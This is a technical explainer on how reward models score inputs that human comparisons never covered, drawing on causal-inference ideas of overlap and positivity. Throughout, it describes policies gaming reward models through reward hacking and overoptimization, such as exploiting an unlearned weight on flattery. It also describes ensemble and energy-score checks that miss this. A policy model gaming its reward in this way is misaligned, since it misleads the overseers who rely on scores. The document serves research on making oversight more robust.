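# How reward models can detect inputs that human feedback does not cover

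## What human comparisons teach a reward model, and where they teach nothing

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's response and returns a score, a number meant to track how much people would approve of that response. Asking a person about every response would take far too long, so developers collect a limited number of human comparisons, fit the reward model to them, and use its scores in place of further human judgments. The scores are mainly used in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a language model to produce higher-scoring responses. The language model whose responses are scored is called the policy. Some papers use the term "preference model" instead of "reward model".

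*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) described learning a reward function from user feedback and then training a policy to optimize it. One advantage, according to the paper, is that users need not give feedback on every interaction. But as a result, nobody has judged most of the responses a reward model scores, and some are of kinds that nobody has ever judged. The model scores those kinds by extrapolating, and the resulting scores look the same as scores that summarize human judgments of familiar kinds.

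Here, "judged data" means the comparisons that people labeled, and "target inputs" means the prompts and responses that developers later use the reward model on. Those responses often come from a newer policy than the one that supplied the judged data.

### How comparisons become scores

Each item in the judged data consists of a prompt x, two responses y and y′, and a verdict on which response is better. To turn verdicts into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give its standard form for language models:

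P(y beats y′ given x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and the sigmoid function σ converts a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training chooses the model's parameters to minimize a loss summed over all judged pairs:

loss = −Σ log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

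A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the model scores the winner 1 point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point below.

These formulas use only differences between scores for the same prompt. If we add any function c(x) of the prompt to every score, the difference is [r(x, y) + c(x)] − [r(x, y′) + c(x)], where c(x) cancels, so the probabilities and the loss stay the same. For example, if 75% of judges prefer the first response, the formula implies a difference of log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10. Scores of 4.10 and 3.00 and scores of −6.90 and −8.00 fit this result equally well. Comparisons therefore identify only the reward difference, which is the score of one response minus that of another to the same prompt.

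This particular ambiguity does little harm. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) state the policy that reinforcement learning approximates. It multiplies each response's old probability by e^(β·r), where β sets the strength of the training, and then normalizes the probabilities for each prompt so that they sum to 1. Adding a shift c(x) to the rewards multiplies every response to a prompt by the same factor, which the normalizing step removes. The ambiguity does mean that scores cannot be compared across prompts.

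In the classical theory, the scores of a fixed set of items are unique, up to a common shift, only if a chain of comparisons connects every item to every other, according to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026). If no comparison links two groups of items, raising all the scores in one group by the same amount leaves the fit unchanged. Language models complicate this because almost every response occurs only once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the classical results do not carry over directly, since a single network has to score all prompt-response pairs. Comparisons then connect responses through features that different texts share. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that score comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect.

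### Being judged as a treatment

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments, has precise terms for missing connections of this sort. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) starts from potential outcomes. A person with a headache has one outcome if they take aspirin and another if they do not, and an observer sees only one. The propensity score e(x) is the probability that a unit with characteristics x receives the treatment. Unconfoundedness means that, among units with the same x, receiving the treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes. Overlap, also called positivity, requires 0 < e(x) < 1, so every kind of unit has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Strict overlap requires e(x) to stay within fixed bounds, such as 0.05 and 0.95, which becomes very restrictive when x has many components.

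The terms "treatment" and "outcome" can be applied to preference data in more than one way. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the texts shown to a person as the treatment and the person's verdict as the outcome, which suits questions about what makes people prefer a response. For questions about coverage, the treatment should instead be whether the texts were judged at all.

| Causal inference | Reward modeling |
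|---|---|
| Unit | A prompt with two responses |
| Characteristics x | Features of the prompt and of both responses |
| Treatment | Being judged |
| Outcome under treatment | The verdict people would give if someone asked them |
| Outcome without treatment | None: an unjudged pair has no verdict |
| Propensity score e(x) | The chance that a pair with features x gets a verdict |
| Unconfoundedness | Judged and unjudged pairs with the same features would draw the same verdicts on average |
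| Overlap | e(x) > 0 for every x that occurs among the target inputs |

The closest precedent comes from medicine, where researchers want to apply the results of a randomized trial to patients who were not in it. *Generalizing causal inferences from individuals in randomized trials to all trial-eligible individuals* (2017) treats this as a missing-data problem, in which outcomes are available only for trial participants. Similarly, in preference data, labels are available only for the comparisons that people judged.

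The condition in the last row of the table is weaker than ordinary overlap. Estimating a treatment's average effect requires both treated and untreated units of every kind. For a reward model, we don't need to estimate the verdict on a pair "without judgment", so e(x) needs no upper limit. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) states the matching condition for trials, which is that the probability of participation must be above zero for every kind of patient in the target population but can equal 1. For reward models, the judged data must cover the target inputs, but it can also include kinds of inputs that the target lacks.

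Suppose a reward model is trained on 700 judged pairs about programming and 300 about poetry. A company that uses it only on programming questions has no coverage problem, and the poetry pairs are surplus. If another company uses it on programming and chemistry, it has a serious coverage problem because none of the pairs are about chemistry. A symmetric measure of the difference between the judged data and a company's questions would flag both companies, even though only the second has a coverage problem.

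Several datasets together can cover a range of inputs that no single dataset covers. *Estimating the Effect of a Low Nicotine Standard on Smoking Behavior* (2026) pools multiple trials and requires only that they collectively cover the target population. It adds that even this may be doubtful, because eligibility criteria can keep some groups out of every trial. Preference datasets carry the same risk if their makers all apply similar content filters, because the inputs those filters remove will still be missing after pooling.

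Overlap does not guarantee unconfoundedness. Suppose annotators may skip pairs, and tend to skip those in which both answers contain subtle errors. If the measured features do not record these errors, the judged pairs are a poor guide to the skipped ones, even though every combination of features has plenty of verdicts. Counting judgments therefore cannot reveal that unconfoundedness has failed. Dahabreh and colleagues call the corresponding assumption for trials strong and untestable, to be examined with knowledge of the subject.

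### Contested, thinly covered and unsupported inputs

People use the word "uncertainty" for three conditions that have different causes and call for different remedies.

A contested input is of a kind that people have judged often and disagree about. Suppose 1,000 judgments split 500 to 500. The estimated reward difference is log(500/500) = 0, with a standard error of about 0.06, which is a precise measurement of an even split. Another 9,000 judgments would reduce the standard error to 0.02 but leave the split in place. The split may mean that everyone is nearly indifferent, or that two camps hold strong and opposite views. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that averaging over such groups can produce a model that serves some of them badly. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing who made each judgment and what they were looking for, and additional anonymous labels don't provide that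 information.

A thinly covered input has a real chance of being judged but has received few judgments so far. If 5 judgments split 4 to 1, the estimated difference is log 4 = 1.39 with a standard error of about 1.1, so the data do little to rule out the possibility that most people prefer the other response. More labels of the same kind help here, since 500 judgments in the same proportion reduce the standard error to 0.11. They may also show that the input is contested, which 5 judgments are too few to settle.

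The support is the set of inputs that had any chance of being judged, and an input outside it is unsupported. Any proportion estimated from people's judgments of an unsupported input would be 0 out of 0. Collecting ten times as many labels with the same procedure would not help, because the procedure never selects such inputs. Learning what people prefer on these inputs requires either changing the procedure or assuming a link between them and inputs that people did judge.

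Coverage means only that a score rests on human verdicts, and those verdicts may come more from habit than from careful thought. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley-Terry scores can represent a systematic preference for concise answers or familiar formats, and that such a preference can reverse the ranking that careful judgment would give.

### Gaps made by rules and gaps left by chance

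A kind of input may have no human judgments because coverage is thin or because the data collection could not have included it. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) distinguish these two situations in *Positivity*. Positivity fails deterministically when some kind of unit had no chance, or a negligible chance, of receiving the treatment. It fails stochastically when the chance was real but the sample happens to contain no such case. A deterministic failure makes the quantity of interest unidentifiable without further assumptions, however large the sample, while a stochastic failure makes it difficult to estimate.

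For example, *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* explains that current guidelines rule out clot-dissolving drugs for patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke. A larger registry of patients treated under those guidelines would still have no data on how the drugs affect these late arrivals. A larger registry might help when the guidelines permit a treatment for some age group but no patient of that age happens to have received it.

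The data alone cannot show which situation holds. Zivich and colleagues give a table of 246 people in which one subgroup has 15 treated members and no untreated ones. The same table could come from a population in which everyone in that subgroup must receive the treatment, or from one in which each member has a 1% chance of going without. In the second case, a sample of 15 would contain no untreated members 86% of the time, and it would take a sample of about 300 to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Telling the two cases apart requires background knowledge of how people came to be treated.

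Whether more preference data would fill a gap depends on how the data is collected: which prompts a filter removed, which languages the annotators read, which policy wrote the responses and under what instructions. A rule that sends only English prompts to annotators leaves other languages outside the support, however many comparisons are collected. If the procedure draws prompts at random from all users and a rare dialect has not appeared yet, collecting more data may be enough.

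Collecting more data does not always fill gaps in coverage, however. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance on well-being are selective* used six waves of survey data from New Zealand to ask what would happen if all non-attenders began attending services. Only 2 to 3% of non-attenders take up monthly attendance in a given year, and the paper concluded that even its large sample could not answer the question without substantial extrapolation. Zivich and colleagues add that a larger sample does not remove stochastic gaps when a characteristic is continuous, because exact values may never repeat. Long texts are an extreme case of this, so coverage has to be judged by features that texts share, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar formalize as latent positivity.

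Statisticians commonly fill gaps with a model, which uses observed combinations of characteristics to make estimates for unobserved ones. Zivich and colleagues stress that this adds the assumption that the model's restrictions are true of the population. Flexible machine learning needs this assumption too. In their 246-person example, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) gave usable estimates when each final branch had to hold at least 10 people. With a minimum of 5, it could estimate a probability of exactly zero for the empty subgroup and break the calculation. The estimate for people nobody had observed therefore depended on a technical setting.

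### An example with accuracy, length and flattery

A reward model with three features shows the same thing happening to scores. Let each response have an accuracy, a length and a degree of flattery toward the user, all on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the score be a weighted sum:

r = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × length + w₃ × flattery

The judged data contain 1,000 pairs of responses. The two responses in a pair differ in accuracy and length, in varied combinations, but no response contains any flattery. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the differences in accuracy, length and flattery, the reward difference is w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃. Since d₃ = 0 in every pair, w₃ has no effect on the choice probabilities or the loss. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) states the general rule that two sets of weights give the same choice probabilities exactly when they give the same reward difference for every compared pair. The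 weights are unique if the feature differences span the whole feature space, but here they span only the two dimensions of accuracy and length.

Suppose the fit gives w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 1, and a newer policy produces two responses of equal length. One has accuracy 0.8 and no flattery; the other has accuracy 0.6 and flattery 1. The reward of the more accurate response minus the reward of the other is 3 × 0.2 − w₃ = 0.6 − w₃.

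| Weight on flattery | Fit to the 1,000 judged pairs | Predicted share preferring the accurate response |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Identical | 93% |
| 0 | Identical | 65% |
| 2 | Identical | 20% |

Flattery drops out for the same reason as the shift c(x), because any quantity that never differs within a pair cancels. This would happen even if every response in the judged data were equally flattering, so a reward model can learn the weight on flattery only from pairs whose responses differ in it. The consequences are much worse than for c(x), because a policy can change how much it flatters. With β = 1, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a fully flattering response, against an equally accurate and equally long plain one, by 7.4 if the weight is 2, and divides those odds by 7.4 if the weight is −2.

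Whether more labels would help depends on why flattery is absent. If the old policy was instructed never to flatter and always complied, collecting more labels the same way won't fill the gap. If instead pairs differ in flattery by chance, at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 independent pairs has a 37% chance of including no such pair. At a rate of 3 in 1,000, that chance is still about 5%.

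The model still assigns flattery a weight, w₃. Plain gradient descent adjusts each weight step by step to lower the loss, but the slope of the loss with respect to w₃ is zero at every step, so w₃ keeps its starting value. If developers add the usual penalty on large weights, w₃ goes to zero. A weight of zero amounts to the claim that people do not care about flattery, which is different from having no estimate.

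Real reward models are neural networks that developers usually train from an existing language model, the base model, which already carries associations from its earlier training. Those associations can influence scores where the human comparisons teach nothing. Christian and colleagues compared 10 leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, two openly available model families. Two of the reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data. For the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom". When the researchers trained their own reward models on both families with identical data and settings, the difference appeared again and proved durable. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that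 reward models also rank text from their own base model somewhat higher than other reward models do, independently of the effect of the preference data.

Neither result isolates unsupported inputs, since some of the training comparisons may well have involved love, freedom or a model's style. But they do show that reward models trained on identical human verdicts can give different scores, and that the base model affects those scores. When the judged responses never differ in the relevant way, as with flattery in the example, the verdicts can't counteract the base model's influence.

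## Why confidence and ensemble disagreement miss unsupported inputs

A developer can look for unsupported inputs by comparing inputs with the data that people judged or by checking the reward model's outputs for warning signs. The outputs are easier to get, since some developers publish a reward model without its training data. Researchers have tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the predicted preference probability, the energy score, and disagreement among several reward models. All three can look normal on an input that human feedback does not cover.

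### Confidence in a preference

A reward model's confidence about a pair of responses is the larger of their predicted probabilities of being preferred. It ranges from 50%, when the responses' scores are equal, to almost 100%, when the scores are far apart.

Confidence therefore reflects the size of the difference, whatever produced it. In the flattery example, suppose the base model leaves the undetermined weight on flattery at 2. For two responses of equal accuracy and length, confidence is 62% if they differ by 0.25 in flattery, 73% if they differ by 0.5 and 88% if they differ by 1, so it rises as the pair becomes less like those people judged. A contested pair on which 1,000 judgments split evenly gets 50%, the lowest possible value, even though the data measure that split precisely. A developer who sends only low-confidence pairs to annotators would collect more judgments on contested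 pairs and few on pairs that differ in flattery.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of how reliable a reward model's confidence is on unfamiliar text. The researchers took a public reward model and a set of human comparisons of English summaries, then machine-translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. They measured accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scored the response people preferred higher, and calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, if a model is 80% confident about 100 pairs and right on 65 of them, the gap is 15 points.

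| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses did much more damage than translating the prompts. LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random to vary the size of the shift. When they changed few words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model was overconfident close to its training data. The translated responses behaved like text with about 15% of its words changed, which is in this overconfident range. When they changed most words, confidence dropped too, and calibration became better than on the original text. This improvement is hard to interpret, because people might have no preference between two strings of mostly random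 words. It is also of little help in reinforcement learning, where a policy usually produces fluent text.

### The energy score

The energy score comes from image classification. A classifier has one output per class, and training raises that output for examples that resemble the class. If all the outputs are low, the example probably resembles nothing in the training set. LeVine and colleagues carried the idea over by treating the two responses as the classes:

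S = −log(e^(r(x, y)) + e^(r(x, y′)))

Despite the analogy, a high S does not reliably indicate an unfamiliar pair, because preference training only pushes the winner's score above the loser's. It does not raise scores on familiar inputs. Adding the undetermined shift c(x) to both scores lowers S by exactly c(x). Of the two equivalent sets of scores in the earlier example, 4.10 and 3.00 give S = −4.39, while −6.90 and −8.00 give S = 6.61. A threshold between these values would mark one set as familiar and the other as unfamiliar, although the data give no basis for the distinction.

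S is always within 0.69 of the negative of the higher score, so in practice a high reward counts as a sign of familiarity. In the flattery example, suppose all responses have length 0.5. A pair of plain responses with accuracies 0.8 and 0.6 scores 2.9 and 2.3, which gives S = −3.34. If the less accurate response is fully flattering and the weight on flattery is 2, its score rises to 4.3 and S falls to −4.52. The unsupported pair therefore counts as more familiar under the energy score. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it pushes the policy toward high scores, and so toward low energy.

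Developers can remove the arbitrary shift by adding a training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores toward zero. But if the sum is exactly zero, S depends only on the score difference and carries the same information as confidence. The penalty never applies to unjudged pairs, so the level of their scores again depends on extrapolation.

LeVine and colleagues found that the energy score detected translation moderately well. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary pair, was 63% for translated prompts, 73% for translated responses and 77% when they translated both. Guessing gives 50%. A threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly misclassified 60% to 72% of the other. The energy score did better than confidence on text with random word changes. Since the training comparisons do not fix the level of the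 reward model's scores, the success on translation probably reflects how one network happened to score translated text, and another network trained on the same data might do the opposite.

### Disagreement among reward models

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task. Developers typically average the members' scores and use their standard deviation to measure uncertainty. This is a reasonable but limited approach. Members should agree where the human verdicts they were trained on determine the reward difference, and they can differ elsewhere. Disagreement also has an advantage over confidence on contested inputs. If human judgments split evenly, every member should learn a reward difference near zero, so disagreement between members should be low.

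The disagreement calculation has to use reward differences or remove the arbitrary shift in each member's scores in some other way. Otherwise, two members with the same reward difference can appear to disagree because one gives both responses higher scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pointed out that such shifts make an ensemble's median or minimum meaningless, and added the penalty on the sum of scores to prevent them. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, describes removing the shift as crucial and often overlooked.

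Even a correct calculation can report agreement on an unsupported input. Take two ensembles of five linear models, all with the same weights on accuracy and length, and ask each to compare the accurate plain response with the less accurate flattering one:

| Weights on flattery | Fit to the 1,000 judged pairs | Standard deviation of the reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | Identical | 1.58 |
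| 1.90, 1.95, 2.00, 2.05, 2.10 | Identical | 0.08 |

The judged data give no reason to prefer either ensemble. The weights in the top row could come from widely scattered random starting values, and those in the bottom row from a common base model. All five members in the bottom row predict that about 80% of people would choose the flattering response. The usual penalty on large weights, if strong enough, would remove the disagreement. Training each member on a different random sample of the pairs is a common way to make members differ, but it does not help here because no sample contains a pair whose responses differ in flattery. Disagreement on unsupported inputs therefore reflects how much the developer varied the members' starting points and training, and whether that variation affects the feature in question.

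Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this limit into a formula. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a part c that all members share and a part u of its own, all independent. With J members,

variance of the averaged error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) × Var(u)

Here disagreement is the variance among the members' scores. The shared part does not appear in the second line at all. The paper also bounds how much the averaged score is expected to overstate the quality of the best-scoring of K responses. For normally distributed errors whose average has variance v, and with no constant offset for the prompt, the bound is √(2v log K). Two invented ensembles of five members show what follows when K = 64:

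| Var(c) | Var(u) | Expected disagreement | Variance of the averaged error | Bound on the overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.02 | 2.9 |

The ensemble with a tenth of the disagreement has about five times the error variance. Adding members reduces that variance only slightly. If the correlation between members' errors is 0.8, averaging five members reduces the error variance only as much as averaging 1.19 independent members would, and averaging a hundred only as much as averaging 1.25.

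Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the members' scores can recover the shared part. If we add any function h(x, y) to the true quality and subtract it from every member's error, all the scores stay the same. This change resembles the shift c(x), but h can vary between responses to the same prompt, so it can change which response is truly better.

### What fills the gap where feedback is silent

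Whether real ensembles resemble the agreeing one depends on what determines the scores that the verdicts leave open. The base model is one influence, as the "Love" and "Freedom" results showed. Christian and colleagues found a similar split across many words. Llama-based reward models favor words about agency, such as "success", while Gemma-based ones favor words about communion, such as "friends". The same split appears in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma language models assign to these words before preference training.

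In their own training runs, the gap between the two families was widest at the start, narrowed, and then stabilized about a third of the way through training on 77,000 comparisons. Reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Two reward models from another team kept a large gap after more than 630,000, possibly because that team's method deliberately preserves abilities of the base model. Five reward models trained from Llama would probably share Llama's leaning, so their agreement would not reveal it. Mixing base models helps only if their leanings differ, and models built on Qwen, a third family, leaned the same way as Gemma-based ones, favoring communion even more strongly.

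A reward model can also extend patterns in the judged data to inputs where they no longer hold. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied this with two datasets of human preferences, PRISM and COMMUNITY, which contain about 58,000 and 137,000 pairs. They trained the same small Llama model on 25 random subsets of each dataset, with every pair included in 20 of the subsets. They measured how much the models memorized each pair as the difference between the probability the models gave to the human verdict when the pair was in the training data and the probability when it was not. They related these measurements to 84 features of each response, including its length, its tone and whether it refused the request, and to information about how the data were collected.

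On pairs outside their training subset, the models relied heavily on simple cues, tending to favor responses that were longer, more complex or compliant with the request. They predicted preferences for a short answer or a refusal well only after training on those pairs. The models also picked up incidental details of data collection, such as which of 21 language models had written a response in PRISM, or which wave of recruitment a participant in COMMUNITY came from. Memorization was strongest on easy pairs, where people had a clear favorite, rather than on the difficult ones where general rules fail. In PRISM, this may be partly because training used the strength of people's preferences directly.

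The held-out pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs, so they were mostly new examples of kinds of input that the feedback already covered. The study therefore does not test unsupported inputs. It also reports associations, which do not establish which features caused the scores, and its individual measurements are noisy because each pair was held out only five times. Still, if length and compliance influence the scores of new examples of familiar kinds, they are likely candidates for influencing the scores of inputs less like the training data.

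Other work suggests that these cues can override content. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited the formatting, wordiness or tone of preferred responses while trying to keep their substance. The edits often changed reward differences and sometimes reversed the predicted preference. On the reward model benchmark RM-Bench, their standard reward model with 4 billion parameters got 91.3% of the easy comparisons right but only 41.3% of the hard ones, where surface cues are misleading, which is worse than guessing. Reducing the influence of training pairs that were sensitive to such edits raised accuracy on the hard comparisons to 50.0%. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence across five high-quality reward models. When several models share a bias toward long answers, comparing their scores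 will not expose it.

The form of a reward model also affects how well it generalizes. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary reward models with the rewards implied by Direct Preference Optimization, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The two kinds were about equally accurate on held-out data like the training set, with the ordinary model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the ordinary model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implied reward's accuracy fell by 3 percentage points on average. Accuracy on data like the training set therefore did not show how well the models would do on other data.

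### Ensembles in experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic study of ensembles for this purpose, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with encouraging results. In place of human judges, they used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five much smaller reward models on the same data, with different random seeds that changed only the order of the data and the starting weights of the final layer. They then optimized a policy against the average of the five scores, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

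With the lowest-score and penalty methods, choosing the best-scoring of up to 12,500 responses per prompt did not cause overoptimization, in which the small models' scores keep rising while the gold score falls. Averaging alone did not prevent it when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score by roughly 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and penalty methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small extra penalty for moving away from the original policy to prevent it fully. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance. Because the gold model was itself a neural network, the experiment could not reveal errors that the gold model shared with the five smaller ones. The experiment also did not test whether disagreement identified unsupported responses.

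Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and varied the ensemble members more thoroughly. They pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed and, with it, the sample of text the model saw. They fine-tuned each version five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar human comparisons, these 25 models had almost the same accuracy, with a standard deviation below 1 percentage point. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time.

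Ensembles worked best when their members had different pretraining. On a summarization task, summaries chosen from many candidates by such an ensemble beat the original policy's summaries 90% of the time, according to a larger reward model. Ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%, and single models averaged 85.3%. But all members of an ensemble could still make the same mistake. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the responses contained lists, compared with 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. In one summarization task, summaries doubled in length. In another, where the reward was factual consistency, they became shorter and dropped numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble's uncertainty tends to be high near the boundary between good and bad responses but too low far from the training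 data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

*RewardUQ* compared four newer methods. One trains 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, and another trains 8 sets of adapters, small additions that adjust the whole model. A third, dropout, switches off random parts of a single model 20 times and measures how much the reward varies. The last attaches a Bayesian linear layer, whose uncertainty estimate is a version of the leverage formula. The study trained them on preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs and tested them on the benchmark RewardBench. Its main measure rewarded confident predictions that were correct and penalized those that were wrong.

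No method was consistently best. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but fell behind the 20 small networks on the smallest dataset. The size and prior training of the starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. This dependence is a weakness for detecting gaps in human feedback, because networks on top of a frozen model can use only the features it computes. If those features barely distinguish flattering responses from plain ones, all 20 networks will score the two kinds similarly. *RewardUQ* did not test the methods inside reinforcement learning, so it does not show how they behave once training pushes a policy toward high scores.

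### When disagreement does follow a gap

Disagreement can still serve as a warning. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, reward models agreed less on how to rank a policy's responses as reinforcement learning moved it away from the original policy, although this disagreement did not catch the lists and long summaries. Agreement was lowest between models with different pretraining. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for detecting unfamiliar situations in reinforcement learning, notes that models trained on the same data often disagree more where that data gives weak support, but treats disagreement only as a proxy for uncertainty.

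Ensemble disagreement can expose mistakes only if they differ between members. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes this point about groups of language models that all answer a question wrongly, where comparing the answers reveals the failure only if they differ. High disagreement on reward differences is thus a good reason to examine an input, particularly if the members have different base models, but low disagreement is weak evidence that people have judged similar inputs.

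Even as a way to find errors, disagreement has a mixed record. In simulations of classifiers, *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that reviewing the cases with the most disagreement caught fewer errors than reviewing those with the highest entropy, a measure of how undecided a prediction is. Gleave and Irving (2022) found that using ensemble disagreement to choose pairs for annotation did no better than choosing them at random, and suspected that the cause was a shared pretrained model. Ensembles also did poorly on MOOD, a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

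Finding a shared error requires information from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab show that one stronger judge is not enough, because random noise in its ratings looks exactly like an error that all members share. Using two outside measures with independent errors, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, can remove this distortion. Finding a gap in coverage is easier in one respect, because it does not require knowing which response is better. In the flattery example, a developer who can measure flattery only needs to check whether it differs between the two responses in any of the 1,000 judged pairs.

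## Choosing the features in which coverage is measured

Flattery is easy to check for once someone suspects it, but a general check of coverage first requires deciding which properties of a text to compare. These have to be features that different texts share, such as topic, length or accuracy, because almost no target text matches a judged text word for word. A response with 50 places where either of two words would do has about 1.1 quadrillion versions, and a check for exact matches would treat even a judged answer with one comma moved as uncovered.

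### When shared features are enough

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state conditions under which verdicts on some texts justify predictions about others. They divide the relevant features into prompt features zˣ, such as the topic or the type of task, and response features z, such as accuracy, length and tone. They call these features latent because nobody observes them directly.

Latent sufficiency means that the features capture everything about the texts that affects the reward, so r(x, y) depends only on zˣ and z. Latent positivity means that every combination of prompt features and features of the two responses has some chance of appearing in the judged data:

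0 < P(zˣ, z, z′) < 1

If both conditions hold, and unconfoundedness holds too, then for any pair, including one that nobody has judged,

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L given zˣ, z, z′]

Here L is 1 if a person prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. The left side is the share of people who would prefer the first response if shown this pair. The right side is the share who preferred the first response among judged pairs with the same features. Sufficiency means that people would judge the new pair like any other pair with those features. Without it, the right side would average over pairs that people would judge differently. Unconfoundedness means that the judged pairs with those features are representative of all pairs with those features. Positivity ensures that there are judged pairs with those features to average over.

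Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A linear formula like the one in the flattery example needs far fewer combinations, if the formula is correct.

The two conditions are hard to satisfy together. A longer list of features is more likely to include everything people care about, but it makes target inputs less likely to match judged ones on every feature. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, describe the same tension in medical and social research, where measuring more characteristics makes unconfoundedness more plausible and overlap less plausible.

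### Two qualities that rarely conflict

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when some combinations of features are scarce. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses from 0 to 5 on several qualities, and defined the true reward as ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following. They used this formula to pick the winner of each pair, without human verdicts. They built four training sets of 15,000 pairs, which differed in how strongly the gap in truthfulness between two responses correlated with the gap in instruction-following. They trained the reward models on only the texts and the winners.

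If one response is better on both qualities, a model with any positive weights predicts the right winner, so the weights matter only when the qualities conflict. For example, if one response is 2 points more truthful but 1 point worse at following instructions, and the true weights are ¼ for truthfulness and ¾ for following instructions, the difference in true reward is ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 1 = −0.25, and that response loses. A model that weighted both qualities equally would calculate a difference of +0.5 and wrongly predict that it wins.

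| Correlation in training | Share of conflicting pairs | Accuracy on new pairs of the same kind | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The shares in the second column come from the paper's formula ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the correlation. The formula assumes normally distributed gaps, so the shares are only approximate for this dataset.

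Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 reduced accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on pairs like the training data and by 6.7 points on conflicting pairs. A developer who tested only on pairs like the training data would hardly have noticed the drop. The gap in the top row shows that conflicting pairs are also harder in themselves.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that this experiment comes close to violating positivity but does not strictly violate it. Conflicting pairs are rare at a correlation of 0.9 but still occur, so a model could learn the right weights with unlimited data. The setting is realistic, since the two qualities have a correlation of 0.63 across all of UltraFeedback.

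### Leaving out features that do not affect verdicts

Some gaps in coverage are harmless. Suppose annotators saw only responses in British spelling and a newer policy uses American spelling. Spelling perfectly separates the judged data from the target inputs, so overlap fails if spelling is one of the features. But if people don't care about spelling, their verdicts on the British responses apply equally well to the American ones.

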